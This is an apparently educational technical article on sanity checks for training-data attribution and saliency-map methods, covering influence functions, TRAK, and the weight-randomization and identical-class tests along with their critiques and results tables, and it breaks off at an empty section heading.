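# Sanity checks for training-data attribution: identical-class and weight-randomization tests

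## What attribution scores and sanity checks are

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's output back to the examples the model learned from. For each prediction, a method gives every training example a score, and a high score is supposed to mean that the example mattered a lot. Uses include debugging models, selecting training data and removing the effect of unwanted data, according to the paper on *quanda*, a software toolkit for evaluating these methods (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024). The scores are estimates, and different formulas can rank the same training set quite differently. Sanity checks are tests that take little compute and are meant to catch bad rankings before anyone relies on them.

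A small image classifier is trained on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, frog, airplane and automobile. When the classifier labels a new photograph "cat", an attribution method ranks the 5,000 training photographs from most to least relevant to that output. Nobody knows the correct order, but some rankings are plainly suspect, such as one with an airplane at the top. If the classifier had learned only the labels "animal" and "vehicle", the top photograph for a cat might be a frog, which has the right label but is still odd evidence. A ranking is also suspect if it stays the same after someone replaces every weight in the network with a random number, because it can then hardly describe what the network learned.

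*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) turned these three complaints into formal tests and applied them to fourteen relevance measures. A relevance measure is any formula that scores a training example against a test point. The test point is the new input together with the label the model predicted for it, rather than the true label, because the aim is to explain the prediction.

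### The quantities behind the scores

A classifier turns an input into a probability for each class. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the example's label, so the loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. Nearly all the formulas below use at least one of four quantities.

The loss gradient for an example is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on that example changes as that weight changes. Hanawa and colleagues trained a network with about 12,000 weights on CIFAR-10, so each photograph's gradient has about 12,000 entries. If two examples have gradients pointing the same way, a small weight change that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other.

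The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights. It describes the curvature of the loss. The weights can move much farther in a flat direction than in a steep one before the training loss rises noticeably. For a model with 12,000 weights, the Hessian has 144 million entries.

A hidden representation is the list of activations that a layer inside the network computes from the input and the weights, without using the label.

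The residual is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the example's label and zeros elsewhere. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to truck, and the label is cat, the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The residual approaches zero as the predicted probability of the example's label approaches one.

### The relevance measures

Below, $g$ and $g_i$ are the loss gradients of the test point and training example $i$, $h$ and $h_i$ are their hidden representations, $r_i$ is the residual of training example $i$, $H$ is the Hessian, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

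The influence function comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern classifiers. They start from a counterfactual: how would the loss on the test point change if example $i$ had been missing from the training set? Give the example a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average loss, and the best-fitting parameters move by about $-\epsilon H^{-1} g_i$. Leaving the example out amounts to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the parameters move by $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$ and the test loss changes by $\frac{1}{n}\, g^\top H^{-1} g_i$. The constant does not affect the ranking, which leaves

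$$\text{influence function:}\quad g^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

A large positive value means the test loss would rise without the example. (Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to the example.) The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and weights exactly at its minimum, and neural networks satisfy neither assumption. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe the usual fix, which is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible.

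An outlier that the model fits badly tends to have a long gradient, and a long gradient can produce a large influence on almost every test point. To counter this, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, look for the example with the greatest effect on the test loss for a fixed amount of change in the model as a whole. The result is a normalized score. In the form that Hanawa and colleagues use, it is

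$$\text{relative influence:}\quad \frac{g^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1} g}\,\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i}} ,$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients after the Hessian has rescaled them. It measures how specific an example's influence is to this test point. The first factor in the denominator is the same for every training example and could go without changing the order.

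The Fisher kernel has the same shape with a different matrix in the middle:

$$\text{Fisher kernel:}\quad g^\top F^{-1} g_i .$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of the log-probability gradient times its own transpose. In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) explain the score as a similarity, where two examples are alike if small changes to the fitted weights affect the model's fit to both in the same way. Barshan and colleagues point out that one can write the influence function with $F$ in place of $H$ for models fitted by maximum likelihood, so the two measures are closely related.

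Leaving the matrix out altogether gives the two simplest gradient scores:

$$\text{gradient dot product:}\quad g^\top g_i \qquad\qquad \text{gradient cosine:}\quad \frac{g^\top g_i}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert} .$$

The dot product approximates how much one small training step on example $i$ would lower the loss on the test point, per unit of step size. The cosine compares only the directions of the two gradients and always lies between −1 and 1. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, derived both scores from the same reasoning about a training step, but used gradients of the network's output. They avoided the loss because a similarity built on it depends on the training criterion as well as the network, and because with noisy labels the loss gradient at the end of training points in more or less random directions. Hanawa and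 colleagues use the loss gradient, and "dot product" and "cosine" refer to that version here.

The scores so far look only at the finished network. TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up gradient dot products along the course of training:

$$\text{TracIn:}\quad \sum_k \eta_k \, g^{(k)\top} g_i^{(k)} ,$$

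where $k$ runs over saved copies of the network and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at the time. The sum estimates how far the test loss fell in the training steps that used example $i$. In the ideal version, which follows every single step and one example at a time, the scores of all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in test loss from the start of training to the end.

Representation similarity needs no gradients. It is one of

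$$-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2, \qquad \frac{h^\top h_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h_i\rVert}, \qquad h^\top h_i ,$$

and it is high when the network encodes the two inputs alike. Hanawa and colleagues compute these scores on the last hidden layer and on all hidden layers joined together. They also compute them on the raw input, as a naive baseline into which no information about the model enters. The training label appears nowhere in these formulas, so any agreement in class has to come from the representation.

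Representer points combine a representation with a residual. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network whose final layer carries a penalty of $\lambda$ times its squared weights. They prove that, wherever the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, the network's raw score for a class $c$ is an exact sum of one term per training example. With the usual classification loss the term is

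$$\text{representer points:}\quad -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, r_{i,c}\; h_i^\top h ,$$

and it is the share of class $c$'s score that comes from example $i$. A positive term pushes the class up and a negative one holds it down. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes the price of this neat decomposition: the score depends only on the representation that feeds the final layer, whereas an influence function draws on the entire model.

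TRAK is the most elaborate of the group. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the network near its final weights by a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients of the model's output (the log-odds of the correct class), and shorten those gradients by random projection. Then they apply a standard leave-one-out estimate to the simpler model:

$$\text{TRAK:}\quad \phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i) .$$

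Here $\phi$ and $\phi_i$ are the projected gradients of the test point and training example $i$, the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. The score estimates how much training on example $i$ contributed to the model's output on the test point, and it is near zero when $p_i$ is close to 1. The complete method averages over several trained networks and sets small scores to zero.

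### Retraining, the direct check

Several of these formulas are meant to predict what would happen with different training data, which can be tested directly by changing the data and training again. Leaving out one example at a time takes one training run per example, or 5,000 runs for the small cat classifier. The results are also noisy, because two runs on identical data with different random starting weights can give noticeably different networks. Bareeva and colleagues cite evidence that in practical deep learning this variation dominates the effect of leaving out one example. Garima and colleagues also object in principle that if the training set contains two near-copies of a photograph, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the pair together mattered a good deal.

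Park and colleagues therefore retrain on large random subsets. Their linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the outputs predicted by summing attribution scores over each subset and the outputs of models retrained on those subsets. This makes far better use of each training run, but their evaluation still required training 500 models per dataset, five on each of 100 random halves of the training set. That is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a very large model.

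At the other extreme, one can look at the top few training examples and judge whether they make sense. Park and colleagues call this useful but "often subjective and unreliable". The identical class and subclass tests replace this judgment with a count of class or subclass matches. The sanity checks take little extra work. The identical class test needs only existing labels, the weight-randomization test needs a second round of scoring with an untrained network, and the identical subclass test needs one extra model, trained on merged labels.

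### The three tests and their chance levels

Write $R(z, z_i)$ for the relevance of training example $z_i$ to test point $z$.

For the weight-randomization test, compute $R(z,z_i)$ for all training examples twice, once with the trained network and once with a network of the same architecture and random weights. Then take Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Without ties it is

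$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the positions of example $i$ in the two rankings. Average $\rho$ over many test points. A measure that ignores the weights, such as the distance between raw pixels, gives exactly 1. Two unrelated rankings give a value near 0, and here a value near 0 is the good result.

The definition doesn't specify how close to zero the correlation must be. Hanawa and colleagues used −0.088 to 0.088 as the 95% range for a true correlation of zero, which matches the range calculated for lists of 500 items. For rankings of 5,000 photographs, the range would be about ±0.028, so a correlation can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

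The identical class test looks only at the top of the list. Let $z_{i^*}$ be the training example with the highest $R(z,z_i)$. The test point passes if

$$y_{i^*} = \hat y ,$$

that is, if the top example's training label equals the label the model predicted. The result for a relevance measure is the share of test points that pass. A random ranking puts a random training example on top, so with $C$ equally common classes it passes about $1/C$ of the time, or 10% on CIFAR-10. A measure that returned one and the same photograph for every test point would do about equally well if the predictions are evenly spread. Imbalance raises the bar. If 90% of the training labels and 90% of the predictions belong to one of two classes, a random ranking already scores 82%.

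The identical subclass test begins before training. Merge the original classes at random into two broad labels, train a model on the broad labels only, and keep the original classes aside. For each test point whose broad label the model predicts correctly, check whether the top training example has the same original class:

$$s(z_{i^*}) = s(z) ,$$

where $s$ gives the original class. A random ranking again scores about $1/C$, with $C$ the number of original classes. There is a second baseline to keep in mind, though. Suppose ten balanced classes end up five to a side. A measure that finds the right broad label every time and otherwise chooses blindly gets 20%, so a result between 10% and 20% need not reflect any grasp of the subclasses.

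### What a failure or a pass can establish

Hanawa and colleagues call all three tests "minimal requirements". If a property is necessary for some purpose, a measure without it is unfit for that purpose, but a measure with it may still be unfit. A failure therefore counts against a measure only as far as the property really is necessary, which depends on what the scores are for.

Hanawa and colleagues wanted explanations to be both faithful and plausible. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it is convincing enough to the person who receives it. The weight-randomization test is their minimal check on faithfulness, and the two class tests are their minimal checks on plausibility. The class tests concern one kind of explanation, in which the user sees a similar training image as support for the model's output. If the model outputs "cat"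 and the image shows a dog, the explanation seems nonsensical. Hanawa and colleagues argue that users will take such an explanation for an error even when the prediction was right, and they cite algorithm aversion, the finding that people stop relying on an algorithm once they have seen it err.

This is a reasonable argument about users, but it does not carry over to someone who wants to know which training examples influenced the prediction. In Koh and Liang's logistic regression for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, class and influence do not always match. If the inverse Hessian is left out, the sign of the score depends only on the labels because pixel values are never negative, so every training 7 appears to help a test 7 and every 1 appears to hurt it. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the training 7s turn out to be harmful to the test 7, because the model treats them as very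 different from it. By the same algebra, an image of a 1 can come out as helpful. A correct estimate of influence could therefore rank an example of the wrong class first, and the identical class test would count that as a failure.

Whether outliers are useful also depends on the purpose. Barshan and colleagues observe that an engineer debugging a model may want to see badly fitted, often mislabelled examples, but an end user will find them unsatisfying as an explanation.

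Bareeva and colleagues justify the identical class test differently, arguing that training examples of the same class are more likely than others to help the model reach a correct decision. This claim is about the model, so it is closer to faithfulness, but it describes only a tendency. That tendency allows for occasional label mismatches, but it would not easily explain a success rate near chance across a whole test set.

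The case that a valid attribution method must pass the weight-randomization test looks stronger, because a ranking that stays the same after the network's weights are randomized cannot reflect what the network learned. Still, two examples may be relevant to each other partly because of the data and the architecture, which randomizing the weights doesn't change. A measure that picks this up would legitimately keep part of its ranking.

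A useless procedure can pass either test. A random number generator does perfectly on the weight-randomization test, because its rankings for the trained and randomized models are unrelated. A rule that returns the first training photograph with the predicted label scores 100% on the identical class test, though it computes nothing about how training shaped the prediction.

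## The 2018 weight-randomization check for image heat maps and its critics

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised the weight-randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, before it was used on training examples. They designed it for heat maps (or saliency maps), which score each pixel of an image for its importance to a network's output. They were worried that people judged these methods by eye. A map can look convincing and still carry no information about the network. For example, an edge detector, a classical filter that uses no network or training data, turns a photograph of a bird into an outline that looks much like the output of some popular heat-map methods.

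### Randomizing weights and shuffling labels

Adebayo and colleagues compute the heat map for a trained network, replace the output layer's weights with random draws, and compute the map again for the same image. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. This procedure, called cascading randomization, takes 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with one step per block of layers. In a second version, they randomize a single layer and leave the others trained, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer.

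A companion test changes the data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and trained networks until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorizing the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' heat maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If a heat map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

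The check uses four measures of how similar the maps are. Two are Spearman rank correlations over the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps by their means, variances and covariance. The fourth correlates summaries of the edge directions in each part of the maps.

### Which methods failed

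| Method | What it computes | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes; pass |
| Grad-CAM | A sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes; pass |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The gradient times the pixel value; the second method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image | Signs change, outline stays; mixed |
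| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs) | Almost no change; fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change; fail |

The most striking failure involved a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same heat map for the trained network as for one with completely random weights.

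The results are mixed because gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the weights are. On MNIST, where the background is zero, the digit's shape remains in the heat map after any randomization. Randomizing the top layers of Inception v3 scrambles the signs of the scores almost at once, and the signed rank correlation drops to zero, but the correlation of absolute values stays well above zero. Sundararajan and Taly argued in a 2018 note that Integrated Gradients passes the check when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues report results with and without signs and treat the gap as a warning against visual inspection.

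The architecture can also draw edges by itself. Take a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k,l\in\{-1,0,1\}} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl} ,$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

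In the original experiment, whether a method passed could depend on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores are at the high end, along with those of the two methods that fail, although Adebayo and colleagues count it as a pass. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Both methods pass this modified check, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

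### A conflict with occlusion tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two ways of evaluating heat maps. An occlusion test blurs the patches that a heat map scores highest and measures how fast the network's confidence in its prediction falls, which should be quickly if the map is faithful to the output. Binder and colleagues ran this test with three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring 30 patches in each. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three under weight randomization.

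The conflict alone does not show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues concede that a partly blurred photograph is an unnatural input and that altering the image in other ways gives different results. Several of them had introduced LRP, one of the methods that benefit from their critique. They rely more on two mathematical arguments about the randomization test.

### Why noise scores well

For a patch $A$ of the original map and the matching patch $B$ of the map after randomization, SSIM has the form

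$$m\cdot\frac{c+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)} ,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $m$ is a factor between −1 and 1 that depends only on the two patches' means. The randomization test rewards a low value. Hold the means and variances fixed and suppose the covariance is not negative. The absolute value is then smallest when the covariance is zero, where it is at most $c/(c+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B))$. Independent random noise has exactly this zero covariance, so a map of pure noise gets the best possible score.

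Switching to another measure doesn't help. In an earlier version of the paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove the same result for Spearman's correlation and squared error. When each map is scaled so that its mean squared score is 1, two uncorrelated maps with mean zero have a mean squared error of 2. The errors for the gradient and Integrated Gradients were close to 2.

The 2018 paper already contained evidence that a low similarity can come from noise. To calibrate their measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs to random masks, and all four average similarities were within 0.002 of zero. The comparison also confirmed that a high similarity is meaningful.

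This affects real methods because gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, suggest that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients even noisier. So when the gradient passes the test, it is unclear how much of the change in the heat map comes from losing the trained weights and how much comes from noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use the test to rank methods.

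### What randomizing from the top leaves intact

The other argument concerns the cascade, which randomizes layers starting at the output and so leaves the lower layers trained until late. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the randomized upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g(\phi(x))$ cannot respond to it either, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized everything above layer 12 of the classifier VGG-16, using five random seeds. In the LRP maps, a lake's surface and a lawn still had low relevance, and the outline of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible.

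Large activations also tend to keep their importance. Consider a neuron in a newly randomized layer, with weights drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. Suppose it has a group $X_L$ of large inputs and a group $X_S$ of small ones, and that every large input is at least $K$ times every small one. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small inputs match or exceed it is at most

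$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}\right).$$

For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this probability is about 3%. It rises to 25% if there are a hundred times as many small inputs as large ones, so the result depends on how the activations are distributed. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them low.

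A ResNet preserves even more, because its skip connections copy activations past a group of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original ones and the heat maps barely changed. Since the output had changed little, an explanation that changed completely would have been misleading.

These arguments explain why a good map may change slowly during the cascade. They are much weaker once every layer is random, because no trained $\phi$ remains. In particular, they don't explain why Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map for the bone X-ray with no trained weights.

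### The 2024 repair

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that includes two of Binder's co-authors, proposed two modified tests. The "smooth" version adds slight noise to the input 50 times and averages the resulting heat maps before comparing the trained and randomized networks. Averaging removes much of the noise that had made gradient methods look good. The gradient methods' similarity scores rose strongly, while those of Guided Backpropagation hardly moved. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

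The "efficient" version drops the comparison of maps. It randomizes the entire network at once and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity,

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)} ,$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the pixel scores. A positive value is good. Pure noise is about equally complex both times and scores near zero, which removes its advantage. However, a method that produced a completely different map of equal complexity would also score zero, so this version tests for growing disorder rather than for change.

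The new rankings differ considerably from the old ones. Guided Backpropagation moves above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Random maps score lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranks slightly below them.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's scores stay steady under minor disturbances of the input or the network and change under severe ones. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods. The new versions were a modest improvement. At least one scored higher than the original in every combination, though sometimes by only 0.001, and each scored lower than the original in four of the 16.

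Randomizing only the first or last layer was enough to reduce ImageNet accuracy to chance. But the heat maps changed much more when Hedström and colleagues randomized layers starting from the input end rather than the output end. Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected, then showed a clear dependence on the weights.

Neither group of critics rejects the principle that an explanation should depend on the weights. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect. This is close to a modest reading of the original paper, in which Adebayo and colleagues hope for more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". However, they also say that one can safely reject a method whose invariances do not suit the task. But all the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested pass the yes-or-no check, including Guided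 Backpropagation, so it does little to distinguish the methods in common use.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use the test, and its results still depend on choices like these. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, a 2025 paper on a method that treats the network as a black box, randomizing one layer left a rank correlation of 0.09 when starting at the output end and 0.30 when starting at the input end. Hedström and colleagues found the reverse pattern. For the heat maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), Pearson's correlation shows more similarity after randomization than rank correlation does.

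In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) applied the original test and both revised versions to 90 networks of three architectures, saved at different stages of training. Grad-CAM scored zero or close to it on all three tests. Göller and colleagues treat low scores as good on all three, so this would count as an excellent result. But under Hedström and colleagues' definition of the efficient version, zero means that complexity did not rise, which is no evidence in the method's favor. Göller and colleagues draw neither conclusion, because they suspect that noisy gradients distorted the scores, and they call these tests unsuited to Grad-CAM.

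They also report results for CRAFT, a method that explains predictions through recurring visual concepts. In two of the three architectures, the more accurate the network was, the more similar its explanations remained after randomization. They interpret this as a sign that the explanations depended less on what the network had learned, yet in their introduction they list an improvement on this criterion among their findings.

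Angelakis (2026) gives the test a smaller role in *qZACH-ViT*, a study of a compact classifier for medical images. The study includes 168 randomization checks alongside 21,600 other evaluations of explanations, and Angelakis treats no single score as decisive.

### From pixels to training examples

The objection about noise also applies to rankings of training examples, because the proof for Spearman's correlation does not depend on what the scores refer to. Even partial noise can make a measure look more dependent on the weights than it is. Suppose the scores from the trained and random networks would have a Pearson correlation of 0.6 without noise. If independent noise doubles the variance of each set, the correlation falls to 0.3, although the measure depends on the weights no more than before. One can check for noise by using the same trained network to score slightly altered copies of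 the same test point. If those rankings already disagree, a low correlation with the random network is weak evidence that the measure depends on the weights. The identical class test also detects pure noise.

Influence scores can be strongly negative, so ranking by signed score puts the most harmful examples at the bottom, while ranking by absolute value puts them near the top. The two rankings can give different correlations after the weights are randomized, as they did for Integrated Gradients in the image heat-map tests.

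The objection to the cascade mostly does not apply to Hanawa and colleagues, because they compare a trained network with one whose weights are all random. The data and the architecture still influence the comparison. For instance, two nearly identical photographs produce similar activations even in a random network.

SSIM, edge directions and the resemblance to an edge detector apply only to heat maps, since a list of training examples has no spatial layout. The label-shuffling test would transfer poorly to training-data attribution because many attribution formulas use the training label directly. Shuffling the labels would change their scores even if those scores did not depend on anything the network had learned.

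Randomization checks can conflict with retraining tests for training-data attribution, much as they do with occlusion tests for heat maps. Retraining without some examples produces a normal network fitted to slightly different data, whereas blurring patches produces an unnatural image. Retraining is therefore a better basis than the size of the drop in correlation after randomization for ranking methods meant to predict the effect of training data.

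## The 2021 weight-randomization test of fourteen relevance measures

Hanawa and colleagues applied the weight-randomization test, nearly unchanged, to training examples instead of heat maps, and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. They describe their work as the first empirical evaluation of existing relevance measures for explanations that point to similar examples.

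### Six datasets and thirteen models

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training examples | Models (number of weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 5,500 | Logistic regression (8,000), convolutional network (12,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 10 | 5,000 | Logistic regression (31,000), convolutional network (12,000), MobileNetV2 (2.2 million) |
| TREC | Questions, by category | 6 | 2,726 | Logistic regression (7,000), Bi-LSTM (20,000) |
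| AGNews | News articles, by topic | 4 | 6,000 | Logistic regression (9,000), Bi-LSTM (27,000) |
| Vehicle | Vehicle types, from 18 features | 4 | 423 | Logistic regression (76), three-layer network (1,000) |
| Segment | Image regions, from 19 features | 7 | 924 | Logistic regression (140), three-layer network (1,000) |

A Bi-LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. MobileNetV2 is a compact image classifier from 2018.

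Nine of the fourteen measures apply one of the three similarity formulas to the raw input, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers. The other five are the influence function, relative influence, the Fisher kernel, the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the six hidden-layer measures apply only to the seven neural networks.

Hanawa and colleagues ran the procedure ten times for each model. Each time, they trained the model on a random subset of the data, drew 500 test points, and scored every example in the subset against every test point. They then compared these scores with those from a randomly initialized model.

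The test's definition requires a well-trained model, but logistic regression on CIFAR-10 reached only 35% accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 neural networks reached 72% and 89% because Hanawa and colleagues first trained them on the entire CIFAR-10 training set and only then on the 5,000 photographs that the measures rank. Much of what these networks learned therefore came from photographs that the measures do not rank.

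### The correlations

The table gives the average rank correlation between the trained and the random version of each neural network. Values near zero are good.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | TREC | AGNews | Vehicle | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, all three formulas | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last layer, distance | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
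| Last layer, cosine | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Last layer, dot product | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| All layers, distance | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| All layers, cosine | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.77 |
| All layers, dot product | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Influence function | 0.05 | −0.04 | – | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
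| Relative influence | 0.02 | 0.03 | – | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fisher kernel | −0.02 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The dashes mark an inconsistency in the paper. Hanawa and colleagues write that they omitted the influence function and the Fisher kernel for MobileNetV2 because inverting the matrix took too long, but they report correlations for both, and for relative influence, all close to zero.

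The raw-input measures necessarily score 1.00 because they don't use the model's weights. The five gradient measures stay between −0.08 and 0.06 on all thirteen models, including the logistic regressions. The hidden-layer similarities vary most. The three all-layer measures give nearly the same ranking on MNIST for a network that classifies 98% of digits correctly and for one with randomized weights, but they score almost exactly zero on MobileNetV2.

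On Vehicle, the correlations for the dot products reach 0.85 and 0.97, while those for the cosines on the same layers are close to zero. For a fixed test point, the two formulas differ only in the length of the training example's representation, so the agreement must come mostly from lengths. Examples with long representations in the trained network also have long ones in the random network, and the dot product gives them higher scores whatever the test point is. The 0.85 is an average with a standard deviation of 0.33. Because no correlation can exceed 1, at least one of the averaged values must have been below about 0.2.

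### Why random layers keep similar inputs together

Hanawa and colleagues do not explain the high all-layer correlations, but a short calculation gives a likely reason. Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, whose entries are independent random draws with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the expected squared distance after the multiplication is

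$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx-Wx'\rVert^2 = m\sigma^2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 .$$

On average, then, the layer multiplies all squared distances by the same constant, which preserves their order. A single draw of $W$ deviates from this average, typically by $\sqrt{2/m}$ if the weights are normally distributed, which is about 4% for a layer with 1,000 outputs and 35% for one with 16.

A ReLU changes the angles but not their order. If two inputs meet at an angle $\theta$, the cosine between their activations in a wide random ReLU layer is

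$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi} ,$$

which falls steadily as $\theta$ grows. Two inputs that are closer together than another pair before the layer are still closer after it. But each layer also squeezes the differences. Two pairs of inputs with cosines of 0 and 0.5 have cosines of about 0.32 and 0.61 after one layer, and 0.78 and 0.84 after six. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.06, so in a narrow network the random errors can easily reverse the order by then.

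This fits the difference between the last layer and all layers on MNIST. The network has six convolutional layers with 16 channels each, and its last hidden layer is just 16 averages. The all-layer representation also includes the early layers, which have far more entries because the network shrinks the image as it goes. If the activations are included at full resolution, the first two layers supply about three quarters of the entries, so all-layer similarity mostly measures how similar lightly filtered images are.

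For the correlations to stay high, both the random network and the trained network must preserve input similarity. On MNIST, training doesn't need to rearrange the images much, because the nearest image by raw pixels already has the predicted class for 93% of test points. The figure for the small CIFAR-10 network is 26%, so training has to rearrange the images much more, and the all-layer correlations fall to about 0.1 with the same architecture. Random networks can also preserve some similarity between texts. A random Bi-LSTM starts from random word vectors, but the same word always gets the same vector, so sentences that share words stay somewhat alike.

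A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a measure ignores the weights. All-layer distance uses every hidden activation, and its ranking on CIFAR-10 changes almost completely when the weights are randomized. On MNIST, the trained network's representation resembles a random one, and the measure may correctly reflect this. But when the correlation is high, a user who sees the top-ranked digits would learn little about the effects of training.

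### Where a pass begins

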